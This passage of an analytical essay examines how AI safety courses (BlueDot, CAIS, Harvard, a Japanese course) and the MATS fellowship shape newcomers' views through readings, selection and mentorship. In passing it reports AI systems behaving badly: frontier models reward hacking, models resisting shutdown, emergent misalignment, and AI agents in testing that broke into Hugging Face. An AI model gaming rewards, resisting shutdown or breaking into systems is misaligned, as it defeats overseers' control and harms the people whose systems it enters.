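The readings have changed more than the ideas. The 2026 lesson has a different piece on specification gaming, and *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, brings together the main ideas of Ngo's second week. Someone who took the course in 2022 and someone who took it in 2026 would have read almost none of the same pieces in these early lessons, but they could still easily discuss misaligned goals with each other.

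The kind of evidence has changed more. In 2022, participants learned about misaligned goals mainly from toy experiments and philosophical argument. The 2026 lesson includes *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes commercial models that find ways to score well without doing the task. Later in the course, participants can choose one of four AI companies and study how it tests its models. The Anthropic option in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* includes the company's safety policy and its reports on two recent models. Participants can now check some claims against observed behaviour, though the companies that chose and described the tests have an interest in how the results look.

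BlueDot now also writes many of its own readings. Adam Jones, then on its staff, wrote *What is AI alignment?*, and Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that the team had created much more of its own material for that round. Participants rated these explanations among the best they read. Thousands of beginners therefore get the same account, including its emphasis and any mistakes.

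### Courses built elsewhere

Many apparently separate courses use BlueDot's reading list or a close variant. In October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) pointed local groups to Ngo's curriculum. TAISI, a student group in Toronto, called its autumn 2025 reading list "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's Alignment course. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the syllabus of a student group at MIT, still has a session on outer alignment followed by one on inner alignment. Counting local courses would therefore overstate the number of independent opinions about what beginners should read.

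Courses with other origins are a better comparison. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, teaches from its own textbook. On the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* page for the July to October 2024 round, the organisers promised to cover dangers beyond loss of control and misalignment, including malicious use, accidents and enfeeblement, in which people depend so heavily on AI that they can no longer manage without it. They also drew on older fields, including safety engineering, complex systems and game theory. An engineer trained to ask which safeguards failed before an accident may look for different causes than someone trained to ask what goal a system has learned.

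Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, began teaching CS 2881r at Harvard in autumn 2025. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (Barak, 2025) opens with disagreement about the future, before introducing any safety problem. Barak presented nine scenarios that an AI model had compiled from published forecasts, including a takeover by a power-seeking AI, stagnation, mass unemployment, digital authoritarianism and an age of abundance. He also pointed out that Christiano, whom the 2022 syllabus presents mainly as someone to learn from, had given AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He left students to decide what this meant for Christiano's other predictions.

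A Harvard student who took Barak's course without ever having heard of BlueDot would still have learned from much the same professional circle that BlueDot's graduates hope to join. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak disclosed that he also worked part time on OpenAI's alignment team, which he called a potential conflict of interest. He was trying to include a range of speakers, and named seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI. Four worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and three at the safety organisations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

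In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe the course furthest from the usual route. They taught it in 2024 to 35 students at a Japanese science and engineering university, over seven weekly sessions of three and a half hours. They justified the course by pointing to problems in present-day systems, such as false answers, bias, privacy leaks and attacks that hide instructions in a prompt. The first two weeks covered machine learning. For a midterm presentation, each team picked a concrete failure and proposed tests and remedies.

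But even this course moved on to inner and outer alignment, and its invited speakers covered agent foundations and the safety of AI agents. Tan and colleagues name no required readings, so only the topics can be compared. The overlap suggests that a shared vocabulary has spread beyond the reading lists that popularised it, but it doesn't show that the Japanese students reached the same conclusions about catastrophe.

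| Course and version | Main topics | First threat model | Recurring readings or authors | Assigned objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, late 2022 | AGI, misalignment, remedies, governance | Misaligned AGI | Christiano, Ngo, Olah | Some exercises and prompts; longer debates are optional |
| AGI Strategy, earlier in 2026 | AI race, progress, harms, defences | Survey covering takeover, bioterrorism and coups | *AI-Enabled Coups* | Readings on disputes over the pace of progress |
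| AGI Strategy, after July 2026 | AI race, progress, harms, strategies | Loss of control | Not listed in the outline | A lesson on objections |
| Technical AI Safety, 2026 | Misalignment, training, testing, interpretability, defences | Misaligned goals | *What is AI alignment?* | A reading that questions evidence of self-preservation |
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society, 2024 | AI basics, catastrophic risks, safety engineering, competition | Overview of several catastrophic risks | The Center's own textbook | Students may write a critique as their project |
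| Harvard CS 2881r, autumn 2025 | Measurement, training, attacks, policy, economic effects | Nine rival scenarios | Work on emergent misalignment | Rival forecasts and open questions |
| Japanese course, 2024 | Machine learning, alignment, evaluation, governance | Present-day failures such as false answers | None named | None named; students question one another's presentations |

### How an accurate syllabus can steer its readers

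A reading list can push people towards a conclusion even if every reading on it is accurate. The order of topics matters partly because people drop out. Jones reported that 67% of participants attended session 8 of the June 2024 course. If the 2022 course lost people at a similar rate, roughly a third of its participants would have missed the week 7 session on governance, after perhaps several weeks on misalignment. Courses can also explain later topics in terms of earlier ones. In week 7, Ngo describes "accident" risks as including "the standard risks due to misalignment" that participants have been discussing for most of the course.

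Questions can be worded in a way that assumes an answer. Ngo introduces one part of week 2 by asking "Why is it likely that agents will generalize their goals in undesirable ways?" A participant who answers starts explaining why this is likely before deciding whether it is. One week 1 exercise concerns the objection that the idea of general intelligence is meaningless because, according to certain mathematical theorems, no method can perform well on every possible problem. Ngo gives a reply and asks participants for three points that would develop it. The reply is good, since a general intelligence needs to cope only with the kinds of problem our universe contains. But participants practise defending the concept of AGI and get no equivalent practice in attacking it.

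Examples have a similar effect. Krakovna's collection shows that AI systems can exploit badly written goals, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Barak required applicants to reproduce a form of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. This is a good exercise because future researchers can vary the experiment and see when the effect disappears. It also means that every student arrives having seen a model go wrong. Tan and colleagues describe a University of Tokyo course whose examples come from hiring, policing and healthcare, and whose central concern is social justice.

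A course's definition of alignment can determine which harms count as failures. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, a podcast of course readings, gives Jones's definition of alignment as "making AI systems try to do what their creators intend them to do". Under this definition, an AI that helps its creators overthrow a government is aligned. The definition is useful because it separates the problem of controlling an AI from the problem of deciding who should control it. But a student who hears "alignment" in every session and "coup" in one may come to treat controlling the AI as the main problem. Ngo's syllabus uses a similar definition, though he asks participants how they would extend it to a group of people. Barak leaves the definition open, asking whether alignment should mean following instructions, having good values or something else.

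Omission is the hardest of these effects for participants to notice. Tan and colleagues reproduce a 2021 survey in which 58% of Japanese students named unemployment as their moral concern about AI, while 3% each named malicious AI and AI mistakes. None of the seven weeks in their course covers unemployment. The course reasonably aimed to teach students how to test AI systems, and such tests reveal little about the labour market. Still, students who came in worried about jobs would probably have left with more to say about models that misbehave.

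A 30-hour course has to be selective, and giving every danger equal time would also be a judgment about their importance. A partial remedy is to tell readers whose judgment the selection reflects. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, written for participants in a fellowship, warns that its selection reflects the compiler's "opinionated views of the field". It also suggests that readers consider whether they agree with each piece and how well its predictions have held up.

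### The place of takeover, misuse and gradual loss of influence

BlueDot and its predecessor changed how they presented threat models, and the changes show how much depends on framing. In the late-2022 syllabus, the core readings for weeks 1 to 7 take about 650 minutes by Ngo's estimates. Readings on misaligned goals and the catastrophes they could cause take 190 minutes, and those on technical remedies take 275. Participants encounter other kinds of danger mainly in the two governance readings, which take 50 minutes, or about 8% of the total. In the same week, participants are also prompted to discuss how worried they are about misuse (people using AI to do harm) compared with accidents and dangers that arise from the structure of society.

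Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which was already on the reading list, described how people might gradually lose influence. But Ngo introduced that scenario as a form of outer misalignment, attributing it to a technical error in what designers had rewarded. A participant who accepted this description would naturally look for a better way to specify rewards.

Earlier in 2026, the third unit of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* began with a 55-minute survey of dangers. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* lists its core readings, which cover AI takeover, bioterrorism and AI-enabled coups. After an exercise on which threats to prioritise, participants could choose concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure, but there was no separate option for misaligned takeover.

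Gradual disempowerment means that people lose control of their economies and governments as AI takes over the work that made those institutions depend on them. The core readings for this option in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* include *The Intelligence Curse* and *AI and Leviathan*. The same page lists Christiano's *What failure looks like* as an optional reading. Between 2022 and 2026, BlueDot moved the unchanged essay from a week on misaligned AGI to a lesson on economic and political power. A participant who met the scenario in that lesson would be more likely to look for remedies in taxes, property or elections.

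BlueDot later revised the unit again. The newest outline, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, has separate lessons on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. Critical infrastructure and gradual disempowerment no longer have their own headings, though the loss-of-control lesson could cover gradual disempowerment. The course now opens with a unit that covers the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

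Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical newcomer, had taken one of these three versions, none of which teaches anything false, and then had to name the most serious danger from AI. After the 2022 course, she would know several arguments for misaligned takeover and several lines of research on preventing it, but she might struggle to describe a catastrophe caused by misuse. After the earlier 2026 course, her answer might depend partly on which option she had chosen. After the newest version, she could describe a loss-of-control scenario and cite a recent incident to support it.

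To find out whether the course versions lead people to different answers, a researcher would need to compare people who took them at nearly the same time, because news can also change people's views. The Hugging Face incident was evidence about what AI agents can do, so someone who became more worried about loss of control in August 2026 might have been reacting to the news rather than the course.

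### Room for objections

Critics often say that AI safety outreach gives too little room to opposing arguments. Organisers want to recruit people to a problem they consider urgent, so they have a reason to choose persuasive material and spend less time checking whether it is sound. Participants may also assume they are supposed to accept the arguments in the readings, and keep their doubts to themselves.

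Some participants have made a similar complaint. In 2023 Clifford, who had just completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, asked others on the EA Forum for their reflections. One participant was glad to have taken the course but had hoped for more arguments for and against AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The participant wrote that there was little of that, "so it didn't change my mind much". This is evidence that the syllabus had a gap, but also mild evidence against the idea that a one-sided reading list makes everyone agree, because this participant noticed what was missing and kept roughly the same view.

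Another participant in the thread also wanted more counter-arguments, but said they knew the vocabulary and main threat scenarios and could better tell when prominent people disagreed. This fits the common-vocabulary hypothesis quite well. They could also now place new facts in "existing taxonomies", which is useful as long as the taxonomy has a place for every important fact. The thread contains only a handful of comments, from people who cared enough about the course to discuss it in public, so we can't infer from it how common either experience was.

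The 2022 syllabus includes some disagreement. Ngo asks how the prediction that AGI will transform the world could turn out to be false, and how likely that is. He also asks whether the readings rely too heavily on current methods of building AI, and participants may write a critique of a reading as their project. Most of the longer disputes, however, are on the optional list, which includes the economist Robin Hanson's alternative to an intelligence explosion and the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI will advance. Ngo notes that Christiano and Yudkowsky are closer than they may appear, since both expect AI to cause extremely rapid growth eventually. A reader could follow their whole debate without encountering the view that the underlying worry is mistaken.

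Most participants will miss an objection that appears only in the optional readings. When BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in its June 2024 course, almost all had completed the required readings each week, but few had done the optional ones. The interviewees had finished the main part of the course, and the dropouts BlueDot contacted didn't reply, so the typical participant may have read even less. *Unit 1* of BlueDot's more advanced course includes Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* and Christiano's reply as core readings. Ngo also warned readers of that course not to assume a consensus about any research direction. But people reach this material only if they are interested enough to continue, and the least convinced are less likely to be.

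BlueDot has since moved some disagreement into the required reading. The core list for *Unit 2* of its AGI Strategy course includes a piece on unresolved debates about AI's future and another on why people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. A third describes the common ground between *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. This introduces beginners to a prominent sceptical position, but through the points it shares with the opposing one. *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a more direct criticism of the rapid-progress view, is optional.

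The technical course includes an objection to how a single type of experiment is interpreted. One core reading in Unit 3 of BlueDot Impact's course is titled *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*. Another is about whether models that resist being shut down are trying to preserve themselves or have received ambiguous instructions. Participants who read both have to consider what else could explain an alarming result, a skill they can use on experiments outside the course. The newest AGI Strategy outline goes further and has a whole lesson called "Examining the objections". It comes in the fourth of five units, after the lessons on harms and strategies, so participants will have heard the case at length before they examine it.

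Discussion can supply arguments that the readings lack. BlueDot's 2024 interviewees particularly liked an exercise in which they took positions on a statement and argued with someone who disagreed. They also praised facilitators who challenged them, for instance by asking whether a claim made by AI companies was true. But the quality varied, and in some groups people hesitated to offer answers. Jones thought the discussions helped "somewhat" with critical thinking and that more deliberate practice would help a lot.

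As many interviewees thought the course focused too much on long-term risks as thought it focused too much on near-term ones. One found it too positive about AI, and another found it too negative. The course may have made participants' views more alike, but those who finished it still disagreed about which risks deserved their attention.

Jones treated part of this variation as a fault. He wrote that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should be motivated to work on. BlueDot planned to change the second session to make both clearer. If participants had missed the argument, this would improve the teaching. But the organisers might not be able to tell these participants from those who had understood the argument and rejected it, and a revision aimed at reducing the number who rejected it would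 make graduates more alike without making them better informed.

BlueDot also asked the interviewees to explain RLHF about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most gave an accurate but vague account, and few could describe how the feedback changes the model. If people remember only the outline of a technique they studied closely, they may also remember that there is an argument for catastrophe, and roughly what it concludes, but forget the steps they would need to check.

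## Selection and mentorship in the fellowships

Organisers choose the readings, the participants and, in fellowships, who will supervise the newcomers' first research. The programmes' records of these choices can help separate selection effects from training effects, although most concern careers and skills rather than beliefs.

### What BlueDot's career tracking measures

BlueDot Impact admitted 342 people to its 2022 course. The number of them working on AI safety rose from 18 (5%) to 123 (36%, which BlueDot gives as 37%) by early 2024. BlueDot credited about 20 of the additional 105 to the course.

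BlueDot staff identified the 18 from application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. To find the 123, they looked for signs of safety work on alumni's profiles, websites and blogs, and sent a survey in January 2024. For the 20 people credited to the course, they read the survey responses and compared the plans on the application forms with what each person did next. They concluded that the course had made the difference for most of the 20, but the final estimate counts all 20.

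The estimate therefore depends on the judgment of people who ran the course, and partly on what alumni said about it. BlueDot could not tell who did the readings in 2022, and its attendance records were incomplete, so some of the 123 may have attended very few sessions.

Even a perfect estimate of career changes wouldn't measure changes of belief, as three invented participants illustrate. Amira arrives convinced that deceptive models are the greatest danger, meets her future employer through the course, and starts work on AI safety. Ben arrives thinking the danger is exaggerated. The readings persuade him otherwise, but he keeps his hospital job. Chloe moves from banking to AI governance and still thinks, as she did at the start, that governments will misuse AI long before any system escapes control. BlueDot's method would count Amira and Chloe, although their beliefs never changed, and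 leave out Ben. It also wouldn't record that Amira and Chloe disagree.

### How applicants reach a MATS mentor

In 2023, MATS was open about designing its outreach and selection to attract people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It recruited mainly from within the AI safety community. It paid much less than its typical fellow could earn in an industry internship, and considered the low pay a useful barrier to people who merely wanted a career in AI. Fellows selected this way will tend to already agree when they arrive that AI could cause a catastrophe, though they won't necessarily agree on how.

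MATS began to advertise more widely that summer, with a Twitter post and a mention on a popular YouTube channel about AI safety. By June 2026, it was advertising on an academic mailing list (MATS, 2026). According to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications fell from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 878, then rose to 2,210 for summer 2026.

That count comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 unsigned analyses, including the study of applicants' risk orderings. It uses application forms, mentor evaluations and survey responses that normally only MATS would hold. Its tables are more reliable than its commentary, which sometimes contradicts them. For instance, according to the commentary, a growing share of applicants have a bachelor's as their highest degree, but the table beside it shows that share falling from 44% to 35%.

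*How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, excluding duplicates. They described their background and motivation and chose one or more broad research areas. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then graded the remaining 1,991 against a rubric. For empirical research, half the grade was for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. Of the applicants, 804 got far enough to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189, and MATS offered places to 126.

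Before 2026, each mentor's group, or stream, reviewed its own applicants, so a mentor with unusual tastes could pick someone nobody else would have. Applicants now usually have to satisfy a common rubric before a mentor sees their application, which may make cohorts more alike in skill. The rubric doesn't grade opinions directly, but the full results from *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* show that how applicants ordered AI risks still correlated with their chances of success.

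| Applicants, by closeness to the reference ordering | Average score out of 100 | Share ranked by at least one mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Closest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Selection shifted the average score towards the reference ordering but left most of the variety in place, despite the fourfold gap between the top and bottom rows. If we give everyone in a fifth that fifth's average score, the mean rises from about 69 among all applicants to about 77 among those whom mentors ranked. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary, falls only from about 19 to 17. About one in five of the ranked applicants came from the two fifths furthest from the reference ordering.

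Some of that shift may reflect research ability, since most of the gap arose before applicants applied to a mentor. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* checks this for 791 applicants in empirical research who did apply to one. If we pick one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the skills grade places the ranked applicant higher about 68% of the time. Adding the risk ordering raises this to about 71%, but the margin of error includes zero improvement.

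Surprisingly, the number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed, such as courses and research programmes, predicted mentors' choices barely better than chance. Personal connections may have mattered more. *10.0 process & design questions* reports that, among types of referee, one from an AI safety organisation was associated with the largest increase in an applicant's chance of being ranked. Such a reference may show that the applicant has already done good research, but it also gives people in the field some say over who joins them.

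Mentors in different research areas look for different skills. In the selection analysis, those working on interpretability put most weight on mathematics and research skills. Those working on oversight and control, which includes ways to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do, put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. This brings some variety of skills into a cohort, but not necessarily different views about the danger from AI.

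### How the choice of mentors sets the research agenda

MATS calls its structure a "chain of trust": advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. According to MATS, 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25 and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but the program had room for about 80.

Twelve advisors rated MATS applicants out of 10, with a median of four advisors per application. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7. It also took some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisors shared biases. For neglected areas, it gave special attention to advisors who specialised in them. It made a late exception for one applicant because they were very prominent in the field.

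| Research area, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Became mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency (how agents pursue goals and cooperate) | 15 | 6 | 10 |

Interpretability attracted the most would-be mentors, but MATS accepted fewer than a third of them, compared with about three-fifths in oversight and control. If it had accepted the same proportion in every area, there would have been 10 or 11 interpretability mentors instead of 7. If each mentor still had the same number of fellows, they would have supervised about 27 people instead of 18. The cohort would have produced noticeably more research on interpretability and less on other topics, even if the fellows' own views had stayed the same.

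Tomas, the invented graduate, worries that ordinary AI systems will gradually take over decisions from people. He applies to several mentors, and the only one who offers him a place is testing models for deception. Ten weeks later he has a paper about deception, a reference from an expert on the subject, and a better chance of getting a job in that area than in any other. His views may not have changed at all, but anyone who judged them from his publications would count him as another researcher who thinks deception is the main danger. Newcomers who read the paper may also take it as a sign of what matters.

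This sort of mismatch is possible at MATS, but the records don't show how common it is. *Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026. Forty joined their first-choice stream, 26 joined their second or third choice, and 24 joined a stream lower on their list. The other 18 can't be classified this way, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Applicants may prefer a stream because of its mentor or location, so a fellow who gets a fifth choice could still be working on a favourite topic.

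The winter 2024–25 figures reflect a deliberate change. After the previous winter's programme, MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant, support mentors in AI governance, and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. One researcher later estimated that between a third and a half of that previous cohort's projects were on interpretability. The researcher feared that strong engineers were following a few senior people into interpretability without being able to judge how useful it was, and came to view MATS more favourably after the change.

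A small group can correct an imbalance quickly, as MATS did here, but its mistakes will spread just as quickly. Six of the twelve advisors worked on interpretability, six on control and one on agent foundations, with some working in more than one area. When a critic objected that outsiders couldn't check the process from such totals, MATS published the names of the ten advisors who agreed to be named. All ten also advised on the summer 2025 cohort, along with five new people.

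The latest figures by research area, from summer 2026, record the areas applicants chose at the start, not the projects they ended up with. Of the 126 people offered places, 107 had chosen empirical research, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, 17 policy and strategy, and 6 computing infrastructure; people could choose several areas. Among all applicants, 76% chose empirical research, compared with 85% of those offered places.

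MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven tracks, including new ones for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. The biosecurity track will bring in mentors who study how advanced AI could contribute to a biological catastrophe. Some fellows will therefore spend their first months of research on a threat model that earlier cohorts had less chance to study.

A mentor's influence can also last beyond the programme. MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension, and about 75% of all fellows continue, according to its call for summer 2026 applications. The extension removes few people, so it probably adds little to the selection effect. But it gives most fellows up to another year in the same network, often continuing the research they began with their mentor.

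### Learning from mentors without deferring to them

In 2023, MATS responded to critics who worried about both naive and overly deferential newcomers. One commenter pointed out that these worries are in tension. Newcomers may be naive because they learn from other beginners and don't defer enough to experienced people.

Ryan Kidd of MATS agreed that a programme could fail in both ways. The field fills up with overconfident people who repeat basic mistakes if nobody learns how experts see the problem, and it gets stuck in its existing approaches if everyone simply accepts the experts' views. Following the principle "download but don't defer", MATS tries to prevent the first failure by selecting people who are good at learning a mentor's way of thinking, and the second by making them examine their assumptions and argue with their peers.

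The aim is sensible, but selection and teaching may not achieve it equally well. Someone who can reproduce a mentor's reasoning after a few conversations has learned it well, and may find it more convincing as a result. Finding flaws in that reasoning is a separate skill, which the same applicant may lack.

The safeguards MATS described in 2023 work mainly by exposing fellows to other views. Seminar speakers disagreed with one another. Fellows usually shared an office with their own stream, so MATS mixed the streams in its housing and discussion groups. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged. MATS also gave fellows one-to-one support from staff who did not evaluate them, so they could raise problems they might have hidden from a mentor.

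MATS noted that fellows spent far more time with their peers than with their mentors, but time is a poor measure of influence. In one early cohort, 61% of fellows said at least half the value of the programme came from their mentor. Peers may also be a weak check on a mentor's views if most arrived with the same background reading.

The most concrete safeguard is a written research plan, which fellows submitted a month into the in-person programme. MATS asks for two to five pages, including a plausible threat model that the project addresses and an explanation of how the work might reduce the danger. Writing the plan forces fellows to connect their daily work to an account of what could go wrong. A fellow may realise, for example, that a better deception detector would do little against the danger they find most likely.

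The plan can also encourage agreement. Fellows justify their choice of project "in consultation with" their mentor, and an outside grant manager may read the plan. A fellow who needs funding has a reason to choose a threat model that the mentor and the funder already find plausible, even if another worries the fellow more.

MATS has published no outcome data that test whether these safeguards reduce deference. The closest evidence is in *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, which compares reviewers' grades for research plans with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The two were only weakly correlated, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published anything.

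These results suggest that the quality of a fellow's plan is a poor predictor of success at MATS, but they don't show whether writing the plan made fellows think more independently. A fellow could get top marks for clearly restating the mentor's threat model, while one who rejected the mentor's view for good reasons could get low marks for explaining them badly.

Mentors' ratings alone can't show whether mentors favor fellows who share their outlook. According to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors score fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". The four scores tend to rise and fall together, and a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation. A mentor's preference for like-minded fellows could therefore raise all four scores.

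A better test would be to ask mentors and fellows separately, on the first day and the last, how likely they think various catastrophes are. Suppose Ruth starts at 20% for a takeover by a deceptive model, her mentor is at 50%, and the other mentors average 10%. If she finishes at 40%, she has moved towards her own mentor and away from the rest. If fellows across the cohort also move towards their own mentors, the mentors are probably influencing them. If they all move in one direction regardless of who supervises them, the cause is more likely to be the seminars, their peers or the news. Fellows could move towards a mentor because of good arguments or out of deference, so MATS would also have to ask them for their reasons.

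### Whether fellows must know the case for extinction

By 2025, some critics had almost the opposite complaint to the one about deference. The head of the organisation that runs LessWrong claimed that half of those finishing a MATS programme couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. A researcher who had been a fellow in both 2023 and 2025 thought this was partly true. The researcher had met people in the 2025 cohort who seemed never to have thought about the subject, although most fellows were very concerned about it. These are two people's impressions, and neither person tested what fellows knew.

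The researcher proposed a closed-book test for applicants, with questions such as why training might give an AI system a drive for power, and why a system smarter than people would or wouldn't be dangerous. Applicants could explain the argument that AI threatens human extinction, reject it, and still pass. But the researcher also suspected that people who had never concluded that AI was existentially dangerous would be hard to teach, and that MATS might need to select those who "already get it". A test of knowledge would give fellows a common vocabulary, while selecting people who already accept the conclusion would make their judgments more alike before the programme began.

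Opponents replied that people can do useful work without believing that AI threatens humanity's survival, and that a good engineer can build research tools out of curiosity or pride in the work. They also argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs people who can execute them. A participant who spoke for MATS said that mentors increasingly cared about research execution rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy, and saw this as a strength of the programme.

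The critics answered that people who don't care about the danger may take their new skills to a company that wants to build more powerful AI, where the pay is better. They added that if all the senior researchers share a mistaken belief about which projects matter, skilled assistants will efficiently carry out the wrong projects. One opponent of the proposed test came to accept part of this, agreeing that mentors want whoever will finish the current project, so MATS might need to give more weight to what applicants will do afterwards.

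If the critics are right about what fellows know, many fellows never learn the reasons for worrying about AI risk, so MATS can't be giving everyone the same reasons for the same conclusion. But this isn't evidence that fellows think independently, because they can defer to their mentors about which projects are worth doing while having no opinion about the risk itself. For example, someone who spends ten weeks on a mentor's deception detector without being able to say why a deceptive model would be dangerous has taken the project's importance on trust.

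Time pressure makes this more likely. One MATS mentor said that fellows' careers benefit most from legible projects, whose value an outsider can see quickly, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. The mentor found most of the projects at a recent poster session rather shallow, and contrasted them with a 2017 internship that consisted of three months of sitting and thinking about AI safety. For the latest cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to do the same. A newcomer with no technical background replied that mentors willing to allow time for such thinking had been incredibly difficult to find.

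Fellows have good reason to feel this pressure. In one early cohort, 75% still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field when the programme ended. MATS reports that 75% of fellows in the 2024 extension published their results in some form. A fellow who spent the summer working out whether the mentor's threat model was right might have learned more about the danger but had less to show an employer.

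The dispute has continued inside MATS. The analysis of applicants' risk orderings cites an internal memo that argues for filtering more aggressively on commitment to AI safety, and recommends keeping the ordering question as a "cheap and effective screen". But the question measures whether applicants rank the dangers in the expected order, not how much they care about them. Someone who had memorised the usual answer would score better than an applicant who had thought hard about AI and concluded that the reference ordering is wrong.

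### Those who leave and those who never get in

In June 2026, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. If many of the others left because they had stopped believing the arguments, a survey of those who remain would overstate agreement, but MATS's figures don't include reasons for leaving.

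It is even unclear which alumni have left AI safety. In its analysis of alumni careers, MATS listed three people who said they were working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model. Another worked on both alignment and pretraining there, and the third was in a startup programme for technologies that might improve AI safety. All three could still have held the views about AI's dangers that they had as fellows.

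*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a survey of the programme's alumni from the third quarter of 2025. Asked what they had gained from the programme, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 support from MATS staff. None of these answers is a change of mind about AI risk. Only 123 alumni responded to the survey, and those doing well were probably the most likely to reply. The employment figures are hard to use because in some cohorts almost everyone appears to work both for an AI safety organisation and for a leading AI company.

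Rejected applicants are a much larger group. In summer 2026 alone, more than 2,000 people applied to MATS without getting an offer. Some will try again, since 569 of that year's applicants had applied before, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of newcomers, though the gap was much smaller among those who got as far as applying to mentors.

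The returning applicants may have improved since their first attempt, or they may always have been stronger than those who gave up. The form recorded only whether they had applied before, so the analysis can't show when they were rejected or how their answers had changed. These figures also exclude anyone who was rejected once and then lost interest. BlueDot's follow-up similarly omits the 108 applicants to its 2022 course who received no offer and would have been a natural comparison group.

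The MATS waiting list provides a good comparison group for the program's fellows. Mentors ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026, and 63 of those applicants went on the waiting list instead of receiving an offer. Mentors had been interested in all 189, so the people on the waiting list should resemble the fellows much more closely than other applicants do.

Suppose that when they applied, half of the MATS fellows and half of the applicants who never got off the waiting list named deceptive models as the greatest danger. A year later, the share is 70% among fellows and 65% among the waiting-list applicants. Someone who surveyed only the fellows might conclude that MATS had shifted opinion by 20 points. Comparing the two groups would suggest that at least 15 of those points came from something else, such as the news or what both groups were reading. With so few people in each cohort, chance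 could easily produce the other 5 points, so MATS would have to combine results from many cohorts to tell whether the fellowship had any effect.

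## Experiments on reading and discussing AI risk arguments

Researchers can test whether an argument changes people's minds by asking for their opinions before and after they read it. If they randomly assign participants to read either the argument or something else, the two groups should start out alike, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the reading. Random assignment removes the selection effect that makes the fellowships' own records so hard to interpret. However, most of these experiments last about an hour or less, whereas an entrant's training lasts months.

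### What the public takes from a single reading

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with short lead texts, that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others saw headlines about present-day harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi also acknowledge that their capability question may have confused the likelihood of a disaster with its severity.

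The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and found no consistent sign that it does. This is mildly reassuring about courses that open with a takeover scenario, because people seem able to take on a new worry without dropping an old one. But people can easily express two worries in a survey, whereas someone who finishes a course usually has to choose one problem to work on.

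In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), most of the 815 participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these packets described the systems in human terms, for example by referring to how models "think", and the other half gave the same information without such language. A further 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic dangers. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

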